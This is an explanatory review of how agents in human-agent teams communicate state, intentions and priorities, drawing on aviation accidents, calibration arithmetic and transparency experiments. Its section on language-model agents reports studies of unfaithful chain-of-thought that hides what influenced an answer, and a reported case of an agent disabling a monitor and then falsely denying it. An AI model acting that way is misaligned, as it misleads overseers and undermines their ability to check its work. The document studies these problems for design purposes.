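# Communicating Values, Intentions and System State in Human-Agent Teams

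## Human-agent teams and what their members need to tell each other

A human-agent team has at least one person and at least one agent, who depend on each other's work and work toward a common goal. The agent may be a robot, such as a drone that searches buildings, or a program, such as one that schedules meetings and files bug reports for a software group. Both are agents because they choose and carry out actions with some independence from moment-to-moment human control. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 studies with human participants, uses "agent" only for autonomous systems that perceive, reason and act within their environment.

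Independence comes in degrees, and an agent can be independent in some respects but not others. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report written with military operations in mind, distinguishes between whom an agent has autonomy from and what it has autonomy to do. A soldier who may act only on an order has little autonomy for that action, while a spacecraft that puts itself into safe mode when it detects a fault has a great deal of autonomy for that one purpose.

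### Teaming and tool use

In an invented case, a rescue coordinator outside a burning office building with thirty rooms sends in a search drone. The drone must choose between checking the ten rooms nearest the stairwell and reporting in four minutes, or checking all thirty and reporting in twelve, while crews wait at the door for the result. The coordinator cannot see inside, and the drone cannot open a jammed door or carry anyone out.

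*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) bases its definition of interdependence on the idea that each party lacks something the other supplies. An activity requires capacity, meaning knowledge, skills, abilities and resources, and a party that lacks some of it is dependent. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that two or more parties rely on to manage the dependencies in a joint activity. A dependency is hard if the activity fails when nobody meets it, and soft if meeting it only makes the work go better, as when one party mentions that it is running late or that rain has started. Johnson and colleagues suspect, from experience rather than measurement, that handling soft dependencies well separates great teams from good ones.

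Such relationships create new dependencies. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a guide dog helps a blind person find the way, but the person then also needs some means of steering the dog. Similarly, once the coordinator relies on the drone for her view of the building, she needs to know whether its sensors work, where it is heading and how to redirect it.

A tool does not create this two-way relationship. An infantry soldier relies heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but the National Academies committee does not count them as team members because they bring no interdependent capabilities or shared understanding. The committee also does not count a group of people as a team if each person reports separately to an officer and gets separate orders. By the committee's criteria, a drone that moved only when the coordinator pushed a joystick would be a tool, even if it had an advanced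 camera.

In practice, researchers count very different arrangements as teams. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 53 experimental papers on "human-AI teams". In one, a person and a face-recognition program decide who may enter a building. In another, two people and an AI system fly a photo-reconnaissance mission. The most common job for the human, in 18 of the 54 studies those papers contain, was to accept or reject a recommendation and make the final decision, which many engineers would call using a decision aid. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over freely from one arrangement to another. Their doubt is reasonable, because a person who judges one recommendation at a time has much less to keep track of than a coordinator whose drone is already on the next floor.

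### State, intention and values

Three messages from the drone show the different things an agent may need to communicate.

"My smoke sensor is failing" describes system state, the condition of the agent and its task at a given moment, including its mode, progress, faults and limits. "I am going to the stairwell next" states an intention, which is the agent's goal and its plan for reaching it. "I put speed before coverage" expresses values, which determine what comes first when goals conflict. The values in this example are task priorities, but researchers also use the word for moral values and sometimes for goodwill towards a teammate. A drone could have the right task priorities without having moral values or goodwill.

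One of these messages is often not enough for the coordinator to work out the others. Suppose she knows only that the drone is going to the stairwell. The rooms there make up the whole quick search and the first part of the full one, so for four minutes a drone that favours speed behaves the same as one that favours coverage. If she assumes full coverage, she may take "nobody found" to mean thirty empty rooms when the drone has looked at ten. Knowing the drone's priorities but not its state is no safer. A drone that puts coverage first but has a bad sensor will visit all thirty rooms and may miss people in several of them.

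People also need to give information to agents. If a caller tells the coordinator that a night shift works on the third floor, coverage becomes more important, and the coordinator has to communicate that change of priority to the drone in a form it can act on. In *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, Holder, Huang and colleagues use "bi-directional transparency" for the ability of both people and agents to get the information they need about the team, understand it and predict what will happen next. They note that far fewer studies have looked at transparency from person to agent.

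These messages are meant to change a person's situation awareness and mental models. Situation awareness is a person's perception of what is happening, understanding of what it means and forecast of what comes next. For example, the coordinator sees the sensor warning, understands that "clear" readings from smoky rooms are now doubtful, and expects to need a crew up there. Designers later sorted the information an agent displays into similar levels. A mental model lasts longer. It is the coordinator's working picture of how the drone or the task behaves, such as her understanding that this drone loses battery quickly in heat. When team members hold compatible pictures, researchers call this a shared mental model. The National Academies committee expects live displays to support situation awareness during fast operations, and explanations afterwards to improve the mental model for next time.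 It also warns that if a system keeps learning, a person's existing mental model of it will become wrong.

Trust is her attitude, roughly her willingness to count on the drone, while reliance is whether she follows it or overrides it. A coordinator may rely on a drone she distrusts if she has nobody else to send. The team needs appropriate reliance, which means following the agent when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, and more trust does not guarantee that. The committee cites studies in which explanations encouraged people to over-rely on automation even when the explanations gave them no meaningful new information.

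### From cockpit automation to coactive design

Much of the concern about what machines reveal comes from aviation. Flight management systems on commercial jets carried out long sequences of actions on their own that pilots sometimes could not follow. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. The first question is about the system's state and the third is about its intention. The answer to the second will often include a priority.

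Their other cockpit example is more worrying, because the automation works properly. Ice builds up on one wing and makes the lift uneven. The automation compensates without alerting the crew, so the aircraft seems to be flying normally. The trouble shows only when the automation nears the limit of its authority, and the pilots then take over late and unprepared. A more capable autopilot that also gave no sign of compensating would have delayed the surprise and might have left the pilots with a worse situation.

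Klein and colleagues looked for a remedy in how people coordinate. In their account, joint activity has four requirements. The parties must enter a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken agreement to work together, repair misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out. They must be able to predict one another's actions and to direct one another. They must also maintain common ground, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

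Common ground takes more work than it sounds, because team members must know that they share information as well as have access to it. At an Army exercise that the researchers watched, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he phoned him to make sure.

Klein and colleagues drew ten challenges for designers from these requirements. One involves a trade-off, because an agent that adapts to its operator becomes harder for the operator to predict, and she may then hold back from adapting to it. They also wrote that no automation existing or on the horizon in 2004 could enter fully into a human-style compact, and that future agents might join teams only in the way that a young child or a novice can.

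Agents have since become much more fluent, but part of that diagnosis still holds. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company had given access to their chats and documents over five months. It could summarise discussions, schedule meetings and file bugs without being asked. Interviews with 17 people from 11 of the teams showed that it struggled to understand the unwritten practices their teamwork relied on. This problem is close to Klein and colleagues' sixth challenge, reading teammates' signals, though 17 interviews cannot establish how often it occurs.

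Johnson and colleagues, two of whom belonged to the 2004 group, wanted something engineers could build from. Their approach, coactive design, reduces the demands of teamwork to three requirements. Observability means each party makes the relevant parts of its status and knowledge visible and can read the other's signals. Predictability means others can reasonably rely on a party's actions when planning their own. Directability means each party can influence what the other does, by a command or by something as mild as a warning. Johnson and colleagues matched the earlier challenges to these requirements as follows; the drone examples are illustrations.

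| Coactive design | Challenges from Klein and colleagues | In the building search |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Revealing status and intentions (5), interpreting signals (6), managing attention (9) | The sensor warning reaches the coordinator, and she notices it amid the radio traffic |
| Predictability | Basic Compact (1), adequate models of the others (2), mutual predictability (3) | The drone finishes one floor before starting another, so a crew can follow behind |
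| Directability | Taking direction (4), negotiating goals (7) | She can send it to the third floor, or switch its priority to coverage |
| Present throughout | Collaborative planning (8) | The search plan stays open to revision |
| Not directly addressed | Keeping down the cost of coordination (10) | Reports stay short enough to read during a fire |

The method starts with an ordinary task breakdown. The designer lists the capacities each subtask needs, then considers different members as performer and supporter and gives each a colour. A performer is green if it can do the job, yellow if it is not fully reliable, orange if it has some capacity but not enough, and red if it has none. A supporter is orange if the performer needs its help to do the job, yellow if it would improve reliability, green if it would improve efficiency, and red if it cannot help.

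In the subtask of telling a person from a pile of coats in smoke, the drone rates yellow, and the coordinator, who watches its video, rates yellow as supporter. The designer can infer from these ratings that the coordinator must receive the video and some sign that the drone's classification is uncertain, and that the drone must receive her verdict. Johnson and colleagues call for only *sufficient* observability, predictability and directability to support the relationships the designer has chosen, and they warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

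They illustrate the approach with results from the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response competition with 26 teams and three tasks. Such a contest can show that a method is workable, but it cannot isolate how much the three requirements contributed, because the teams also differed in their programmers and software.

### The dispute over the word "team"

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks designers should not talk this way. His first objection, in *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book *Human-Centered AI*, is that computers are never legally or morally liable or accountable, and calling one a partner obscures that. He approves of the US Air Force's change from "unmanned" to "remotely piloted" vehicles, which made it clearer who is responsible for a mission.

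He also thinks the metaphor leads to worse machines. One rescue-robot group had its robot send text messages describing what its camera picked up, when a photo or video would have conveyed more detail faster. The designers had copied what a human colleague would do and given up what a machine does better. Shneiderman quotes Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who concluded that "robots fail as teammates" because people expect them to fill a human role and react badly when they don't. He would prefer that designers build "tele-bots" and "supertools", though he doesn't object to users calling their computers teammates. Sarkar (2023) objects to the related word "collaboration" because it credits the machine with the work of the often exploited people behind it.

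The National Academies committee accepted part of Shneiderman's argument, agreeing that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of effective teammates. It kept the word "teammate" because it draws attention to what such a system would have to do. The committee's definition of a team is functional and does not require every member to be human. After the 2021 condominium collapse in Surfside, Florida, responders worked with search dogs and drones, and a dog can matter to the team without searching as a person would. The committee rejects the assumption that teammates are equal in responsibility or authority, and it reports general agreement in the field that the human should be in charge. *No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) adds that systems need more collaborative skills as they become more intelligent, which would make the team idea more useful over time.

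So the two camps agree on who should answer for the outcome. They disagree about how the word affects the people who use it, and experiments can test this.

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, reports the most direct test. The researchers surveyed 1,261 human-resources and finance managers, then had managers from this group review documents with planted errors. The documents were identical, but the managers were told that an "AI tool", an "AI employee" or a human employee had produced them. Across the whole sample, the label had no statistically significant effect on any primary outcome. The exception was among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts (23% of those surveyed). In this subgroup, managers who read "AI employee" rather than "AI tool" caught fewer errors, by 7 percentage points,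 and asked for additional review more often, by 22 points. They also shifted about 9 points of accountability away from themselves, most of it to the AI system. Their organisations were larger and keener on AI than the rest, so it is unclear whether the charts or something else about the firms made the label matter. Because the effect appeared only in a subgroup, it also needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it much.

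Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found the opposite effect, with blame shifting toward the human. In four studies, about 1,800 participants read about a bank's lending team that had made a mistake whose origin was unclear. They rated the human 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the other team member was an AI system than when it was another person. This held even when participants had to imagine being that human. The shift was explained by participants seeing the AI as less autonomous. Both versions described a team, so the studies don't show whether "tool" would have been a better word, but they do count against the idea that people readily shift blame onto a machine teammate.

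In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers said that treating a language model as a teammate helped with brainstorming and early design, where the output is provisional, but made them hesitate over decisions that somebody had to defend. One researcher said that once the system feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore."

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) takes a position in between. It argues that opaque autonomous systems are not people and will not be trustworthy in the way people are, but that treating them as simply machines is no longer responsible either. It describes the humans as handlers, who should use the system with judgment and care. This description suits both the search dog and the drone rather well, because each contributes something that nobody else on the scene can, and its handler is accountable for it.

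On present evidence, Shneiderman's design complaint is stronger than his worry about responsibility. The robot that sent text instead of video was poorly designed regardless of what its makers called it, but the measured effects of the label are inconsistent. Even if the coordinator calls the drone a tele-bot, she still has to find out that its smoke sensor is failing and that it plans to skip twenty rooms.

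## System state and the agent's reports of it

Rubble blocks a stairwell on a drone's route. Smoke hides most of the rubble from the camera, and the drone's software estimates an 80% chance that the stairwell is clear. The coordinator's display has room for only one word per stairwell, so it shows "clear" without the probability, and she sends a crew up.

That decision involves four states. The actual state is how things are, here rubble on the stairs. The perceived state is what the agent believes about itself and the world, here an 80% chance that the stairwell is clear. The reported state is what the agent passes on, here the single word "clear". The understood state is what the person concludes from the report, here the coordinator's belief that a crew can climb those stairs safely.

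The perception gap is the difference between the actual rubble and the drone's estimate of it, and the reporting gap is the difference between that estimate and the word on the display. An understanding gap occurs if the coordinator reads more into the word than the designers meant, for instance by assuming that the drone has also checked whether the steps will bear weight.

The perception gap is not necessarily a fault. Of a hundred stairwells that a good estimator rates as 80% likely to be passable, about twenty will be impassable, and this may be one of them. The display caused the avoidable harm by showing no risk when the estimate implied a one-in-five chance that the stairwell was impassable.

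Different messages close different gaps:

| Message | Gap it can close | In the stairwell | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw evidence | Perception | The coordinator sees the camera image and spots rubble that the software missed | Smoke may defeat her eyes too |
| Correction from a person | Perception | A firefighter radios that the stairs are impassable, and the coordinator enters this into the drone's map | It may come after the crew has started climbing |
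| Confidence | Reporting | "80% clear" replaces "clear" | The 80% may itself be wrong |
| Mode or fault | Reporting | "Camera obscured, using heat sensor only" | She must know what a heat sensor cannot detect |
| Scope of a term | Understanding | "Clear: no obstacle detected, steps not tested" | The estimate may still be wrong |

A team can reach a good outcome even when part of the chain is faulty. If the coordinator distrusts the drone and sends the crew round by the far stairs, she makes the right decision despite a bad report, and a review that looks only at the outcome would miss the fault. Different faults also need different repairs. A better sensor, for example, would not fix a display that rounds 80% up to certainty.

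### Mode confusion

Airline pilots ran into the understanding gap when computers began to fly most of the route. A mode is a setting that changes what a device's controls do or what its displays mean. People make a mode error when they act as if the device were in one mode while it is in another. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes a cockpit where pilots entered a rate of descent and an angle of descent through the same display. A rate of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as an angle of 2.5 degrees.

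Sarter and Woods thought the older idea of mode error, which came from work on devices such as word processors, was too narrow for airliners. A simple device changes mode only when somebody operates it, but an airliner's flight management system can also change mode without pilot input. This computer, which steers the aircraft along a programmed route, changes mode when the aircraft reaches a set altitude, or to stop the pilot from putting it into an unsafe configuration. Pilots can therefore go wrong by failing to step in as well as by pressing the wrong button. They need mode awareness, the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

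In the crash at Bangalore, the pilot had unknowingly put the aircraft into a mode called OPEN DESCENT. This mode could be entered in at least three ways, one of which was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude set earlier. The pilot did this, probably unaware of how close he was to that altitude. The engines went to idle, and the automation maintained speed by descending steeply, regardless of the altitude limits in its program. The cockpit had an indicator for the active mode, but a pilot who expected no change had little reason to check it. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact.

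Sarter and Woods examined such misunderstandings more closely by having 20 airline pilots fly a 60-minute scenario in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had considerable experience on the aircraft and six were finishing their conversion training. Most of the 20 handled routine tasks well, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern.

Just before takeoff, the pilots had to explain how they would abort at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward again if the pilot only pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step. Of the four who included it, one thought it was standard procedure and didn't know what would happen without it.

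Other tests gave similar results. Only five pilots could predict both of the mode indications that appear during the takeoff roll. Seven knew no way to leave the automatic approach mode, and seven more suggested at least one method that would not have worked. During the descent, the experimenters cut the glideslope signal, a radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although the indications had disappeared from the display they were looking directly at.

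These figures do not give the rate of confusion on ordinary flights, because the sample was small and Sarter and Woods designed the scenario to probe likely weak points. Pilots were also asked about the aborted takeoff instead of performing it, and they might have reacted differently with the levers moving under their hands. Still, pilots who could operate the system competently in routine tasks often did not know what it would do in a less familiar situation.

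Of the pilots who overlooked the autothrottle, 15% could describe its behaviour correctly in the debriefing, so they had the knowledge but did not use it. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge. Expanding the manual may therefore not be enough to close the gap in understanding, and the two researchers recommend practice in realistic situations instead.

Sarter and Woods first recommend fewer and simpler modes. They also suggest displays that trace past mode changes and project the next ones, which would help answer the question in the title of one of their papers, "How in the world did we ever get into that mode?" They are more doubtful about software that blocks improper inputs, because it would need information about what the pilot is trying to do. Requiring every crew member to approve every input would keep everyone informed, but would add to the workload that automation should reduce.

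### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

All three gaps contributed to the loss of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how MCAS worked. The software operated only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. When the angle-of-attack reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

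On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS, an automated flight control function, pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they did not fully reverse, and all 189 people on board died. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right, and 157 people died.

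The perception gap came first, when the software acted on a false angle-of-attack reading. The crews then felt the control column shake to warn of a stall, saw alerts that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit, and felt the column become heavy as the nose went down. One bad sensor had caused all these symptoms, but none of them identified the sensor or MCAS.

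The aircraft was supposed to have an AOA DISAGREE alert for the sensor mismatch. The alert did not appear on the Lion Air flight because it had not worked properly since development, according to investigation findings published by World of Aviation. Business Jet Traveler reported a congressional finding that the alert did not operate on about 80% of the fleet. Crews could not rely on a mental model of MCAS either. PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* includes a statement from Indonesia's investigators that the flight manual and crew training contained no information about the system.

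Boeing had expected pilots to cope without that information. In its safety assessment, it assumed that they would notice the trim wheel turning or the column growing heavier, and would follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing tested this with pilots in a simulator, but it produced the stabiliser movement directly instead of simulating the sensor failure that might cause it. The pilots therefore did not face the stall warning and disagreement alerts that both accident crews had to deal with at the same time. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. Business Jet Traveler reported that even in the simulator, one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the problem, compared with the four seconds allowed for in federal guidelines.

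*The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* (2022) calls the case a "catastrophic failure of automation transparency". That fairly describes one cause, but two facts limit how much it explains. The trim wheel did turn in front of the pilots. And on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, with the same faulty sensor, a third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches, which disconnect electric power from the stabiliser. They landed safely.

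By the time of the Ethiopian accident, US regulators had also ordered that the flight manual describe the effects of a false reading. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. The recorded data suggest that the switches were on again later, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. A clearer display might have saved time at the start, but it could not have corrected the sensor or reduced the force needed to pull the column.

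More alerts would not necessarily have helped either. The NTSB compared the accidents with Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew diagnose blocked airspeed probes. It asked for tools that would direct pilots to the most urgent action when several alerts appear at once. The US aviation regulator's review, FAA (2022), covers new flight-control software, revised checklists and a one-time simulator session for pilots, but leaves the broader request for diagnostic tools to a later plan for research and possible rule changes.

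### What a state report can contain

A useful report from the drone might include its mode ("searching by heat"), its progress ("seven of ten rooms"), a fault ("smoke sensor failing"), a limit ("cannot see behind closed doors") and its confidence in what it has found. The National Academies committee reviewed published lists of this kind and found broad agreement on mode, goals, plans and progress. Some lists also include the data the system is using. If the coordinator sees that the drone is working from an old floor plan, she can discount its room count without knowing anything about its software.

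An agent's limits are especially difficult to report because the agent may not detect that it is near one. The committee says methods for showing when a system is near its limits deserve particular attention. To study how much of this information to display at once, experimenters have added it one layer at a time.

An agent that reports its confidence as a percentage also needs to say what the figure refers to. The committee uses a scheme by Endsley and Jones that separates uncertainty about data, comprehension, projection and decisions, and a bare "80%" could refer to any of the four. In the stairwell, smoke makes the camera image unreliable (data), and the software may mistake rubble for shadow (comprehension). Fire may reach the stairs before the crew does (projection). Even if the stairs stay clear, going that way may not get anyone out (decisions).

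Some simple arithmetic shows why the figure matters. Suppose the far stairs always take ten minutes. The near stairwell takes four minutes if it is clear, but 40 if it is not, because the crew must retreat, change air cylinders and go round. If *p* is the probability that it is clear, the expected time by the near stairwell is

4*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 − 36*p* minutes.

The expected time is less than ten minutes only if *p* is above about 83%. At 80% it is 11.2 minutes, so the coordinator should choose the far stairs or ask for another look. The word "clear" suggests a probability of 100% and a time of four minutes, which leads her to the wrong choice.

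The calculation works only if the figure is calibrated, meaning that confidence matches the actual success rate. Of the stairwells the drone rates at 80%, about 80% should be clear. Suppose it reports 95% for another stairwell, but is right only 75% of the time when it gives that figure. The coordinator chooses the near route, expecting it to take 5.8 minutes, but its true expected time is 13 minutes. A report of "don't know" would have served her better than the 95% figure.

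An agent's confidence figures must be calibrated, but they must also vary with the real risk. If 80% of the stairwells in a city's office buildings are clear, a drone that reports "80%" for every one of them is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the coordinator choose between two. A drone calibrated in clean air may also be badly overconfident in smoke.

Users will struggle to tell whether a drone's confidence reports are well calibrated. If it reports 80% confidence ten times and is right eight times, the reports seem accurate, but a drone with a true success rate of 60% would get at least eight right about one time in six. Designers therefore need to test calibration on many cases, under conditions like those of the real task, before showing the confidence figure to anyone.

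The evidence on displaying confidence is mixed. Among the studies the National Academies committee reviewed, one by Stowers and colleagues found that adding uncertainty information improved performance. Another, by Kunze and colleagues, found that it improved trust and helped people take over from the system, but added some workload. Other studies found no gain in trust, and two early ones found that confidence displays affected how long people took to decide. A display can be useful without increasing trust, because an accurate figure should make people trust a weak estimate less.

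### Agents that describe themselves in prose

An agent built on a language model can report its state in fluent sentences, such as "I ran the tests and they all pass." A fuel gauge's reading depends on the fuel level, but the agent's report need not derive from any record of its work. The same model that did the work also writes the report, and it may write that the tests pass only because such sentences usually follow a programming job.

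Many models write out a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the reasoning the model actually used. If they do not match, a person who reads the steps is misled about why the agent acted.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without one of six kinds of hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the remaining cases, a reader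 would have seen an argument for the answer with no mention of the hint's influence.

Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages should not be applied to current agents. The method is also limited because a model can use a simple hint without working anything out, so it can easily leave the hint's influence out of its chain of thought. A plan that needs many steps is harder to carry out without writing some of them down. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues, writing for the evaluation group METR in 2025, argued that chains of thought may be highly informative despite such omissions.

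*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks, even without planted hints. One sign of it is a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. Each argument may look sensible alone, but they cannot both be sound. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, though not entirely so.

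*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews several other ways of testing faithfulness. One is to cut the model's reasoning short, insert mistakes into it or paraphrase it. If damaging the reasoning does not change the answer, the model probably did not depend on that reasoning. Another study in the review compared three reasoning models with ordinary ones and found the reasoning models substantially more faithful. However, it used only one type of hint, which tested whether the model went along with an opinion in the prompt.

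The review also separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an observer can keep track of a model by reading its reasoning. A model may write nothing false and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out an important factor. For the coordinator, an explanation that correctly mentions heat and distance but omits the old floor plan could be as misleading as a false one.

A teammate usually reads an agent's short final message rather than the longer reasoning that precedes it. *Lie to Me* cites work by Xiong and colleagues suggesting that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than its visible output. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also examines differences between the two, in models whose weights are public. Evidence that the reasoning is fairly reliable may therefore not apply to the message the teammate reads.

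None of these experiments measures how often agents misreport the state of their work. A model might conceal the influence of a hint and still correctly report how many files it changed. Outsiders can also often check reports about work directly, for example by rerunning the tests, whereas to find out why a model chose an answer, researchers have to compare its behaviour across many altered prompts.

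### Drawing state from logs and instruments

One remedy is to take state reports from records that the agent does not write. OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a monitor from a program it was migrating and then falsely denied this to the user, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Comparing a program's files before and after a job can show whether the agent removed something. Test results, sent messages and the drone's flight path can serve the same purpose. The records must be stored where the agent cannot change them, or they will be no more reliable than its own account.

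Such records mainly close the reporting gap. They do less about errors in what a system perceives. On the 737 MAX, for example, MCAS responded to an incorrect sensor reading. A second, independent sensor helps if something compares the two and alerts the crew when they differ. The Lion Air flight recorder stored the 20-degree disagreement between the plane's sensors throughout the flight, but the pilots received no alert about it.

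Logs can also omit the important fact. After the previous flight on that aircraft, the captain recorded several of the warnings he had seen. He did not mention the cutout switches that had solved the problem, according to the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The next crew therefore lacked information that might have helped them. An automatic log would have recorded the switch movement only if a designer had included it. Similarly, because the AOA DISAGREE alert was disabled, the crew could not report it and maintenance staff could not use it to find the faulty sensor.

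The volume of logs is another difficulty, because a software agent may produce thousands of entries in an afternoon. Sarter and Woods found that pilots struggled to interpret far fewer indications under time pressure. A team could ask a language model to summarise the log, but the summary would need checking too. Logs also contain actions and measurements but little about why the agent preferred one action to another.

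It makes sense to draw the parts of the drone's report from different sources. The room count can come from its flight path, and the warning about the smoke sensor from an automatic self-test. If the drone also writes a sentence about the stairwell, the display can label it as the drone's assessment and show it next to the camera image and a tested confidence figure. The coordinator can then see that "80% clear" is an estimate made through smoke, and ask for a second look before anyone climbs the stairs.

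## Experiments on showing operators an agent's state, reasoning and forecasts

A drone's display can show the coordinator where the drone is, why it chose its route and what it expects to find along the way. Each piece of information may help her decide, but reading it takes attention she needs for the radio and the crews. Experimenters study this trade-off by giving people the same task and varying how much of this information the display shows.

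### The SAT model

Many of these experiments base their displays on the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). The paper defines transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. The model sorts this information into three levels, based on perception, comprehension and projection, the three parts of situation awareness.

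| Level | What the display shows | Message from the drone | What the coordinator can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | "Seven of ten rooms searched. Taking the near stairwell to floor three." | Get a crew ready for floor three |
| 2 | The reasoning behind the actions, and the constraints on them | "Near stairwell chosen because the corridor to the far one is too hot." | Tell the drone that a crew has since cooled the corridor |
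| 3 | Forecasts, the chance of success and the uncertainty | "80% chance that the stairwell is clear. Arrival in two minutes with 35% battery." | Decide whether the crew should wait for the drone |

An operator can use level 3 without level 2. Chen and colleagues note that someone short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. When a crew is waiting at the door, the coordinator often doesn't need to know the temperature of the far corridor.

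Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with transparency, because the operator has more to read, but they did not expect trust to rise. They thought the agent could offset some of the extra workload by calculating figures for the operator, such as the chance of success. If level 3 helps in an experiment, the reason may therefore be that it saves operators some arithmetic, whether or not they understand the agent any better.

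A later paper from the same line of research, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), extends the model to two-way communication. The person also shares goals, reasoning and forecasts with the agent, and each keeps the other informed about who is responsible for which part of the job. For example, an agent might report that its plan respects three constraints. The operator knows from an intelligence report that one no longer matters and tells the agent to drop it. The agent makes a new plan and updates its forecasts, then plans again if events don't match them. The person still has a privileged say in the agent's decisions. The experiments in the paper varied only what the agent told the person.

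### The Autonomous Squad Member

The Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated ground robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had 45 students monitor it in three groups. The first group saw only the robot's current status. The second also saw which areas of terrain would help or hinder it. The third saw all of this plus the robot's projected status and the uncertainty involved. While monitoring the robot, the students answered questions about what it was doing.

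The researchers predicted that each addition would improve the answers, but the groups did not differ significantly in awareness or workload. On one trust questionnaire, scores rose over the session only among students who saw status and terrain without forecasts. With only 45 people split into three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* summarises a later experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues that was better able to detect differences between the displays. Each participant used four versions of a redesigned display, in varying order, so differences between people did not obscure the comparison. The versions showed level 1, levels 1 and 2, all three levels without uncertainty, and all three with it. Participants also had to watch the surroundings for threats.

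With all three levels, participants understood the robot's reasoning better than with two and predicted its future state better than with either smaller display. These effects on awareness were modest, with η² (eta squared, the share of the variation in scores associated with the display) between 0.06 and 0.07. Trust was also highest with three levels (η² of about 0.10). Workload did not change, and marking uncertainty brought no further gain.

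Forecasts improved participants' understanding of the robot's reasoning, which is odd because the two-level display already showed its main motive. It is less surprising that participants also made better predictions. The three-level display stated how long the robot would take and what resources it would use, so participants may have remembered what they had read. This information is useful to a soldier, but the result does not show that a soldier could predict the robot's behaviour once the forecast was off the screen.

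Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, reviewed the tests of the model and concluded that nobody had yet validated it. Designers had put the same kind of information at different levels in different displays, even in the laboratory that developed the model. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted a baseline condition, because finding that three levels work better than one doesn't show what the first level contributes.

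### Advice that is sometimes wrong

It is easier to test whether people remember what a robot is doing than to test how they decide whether to follow its advice. In the IMPACT project, students managed several uncrewed vehicles defending a military base. For each mission, an agent proposed a preferred plan and a backup, and the student chose between them.

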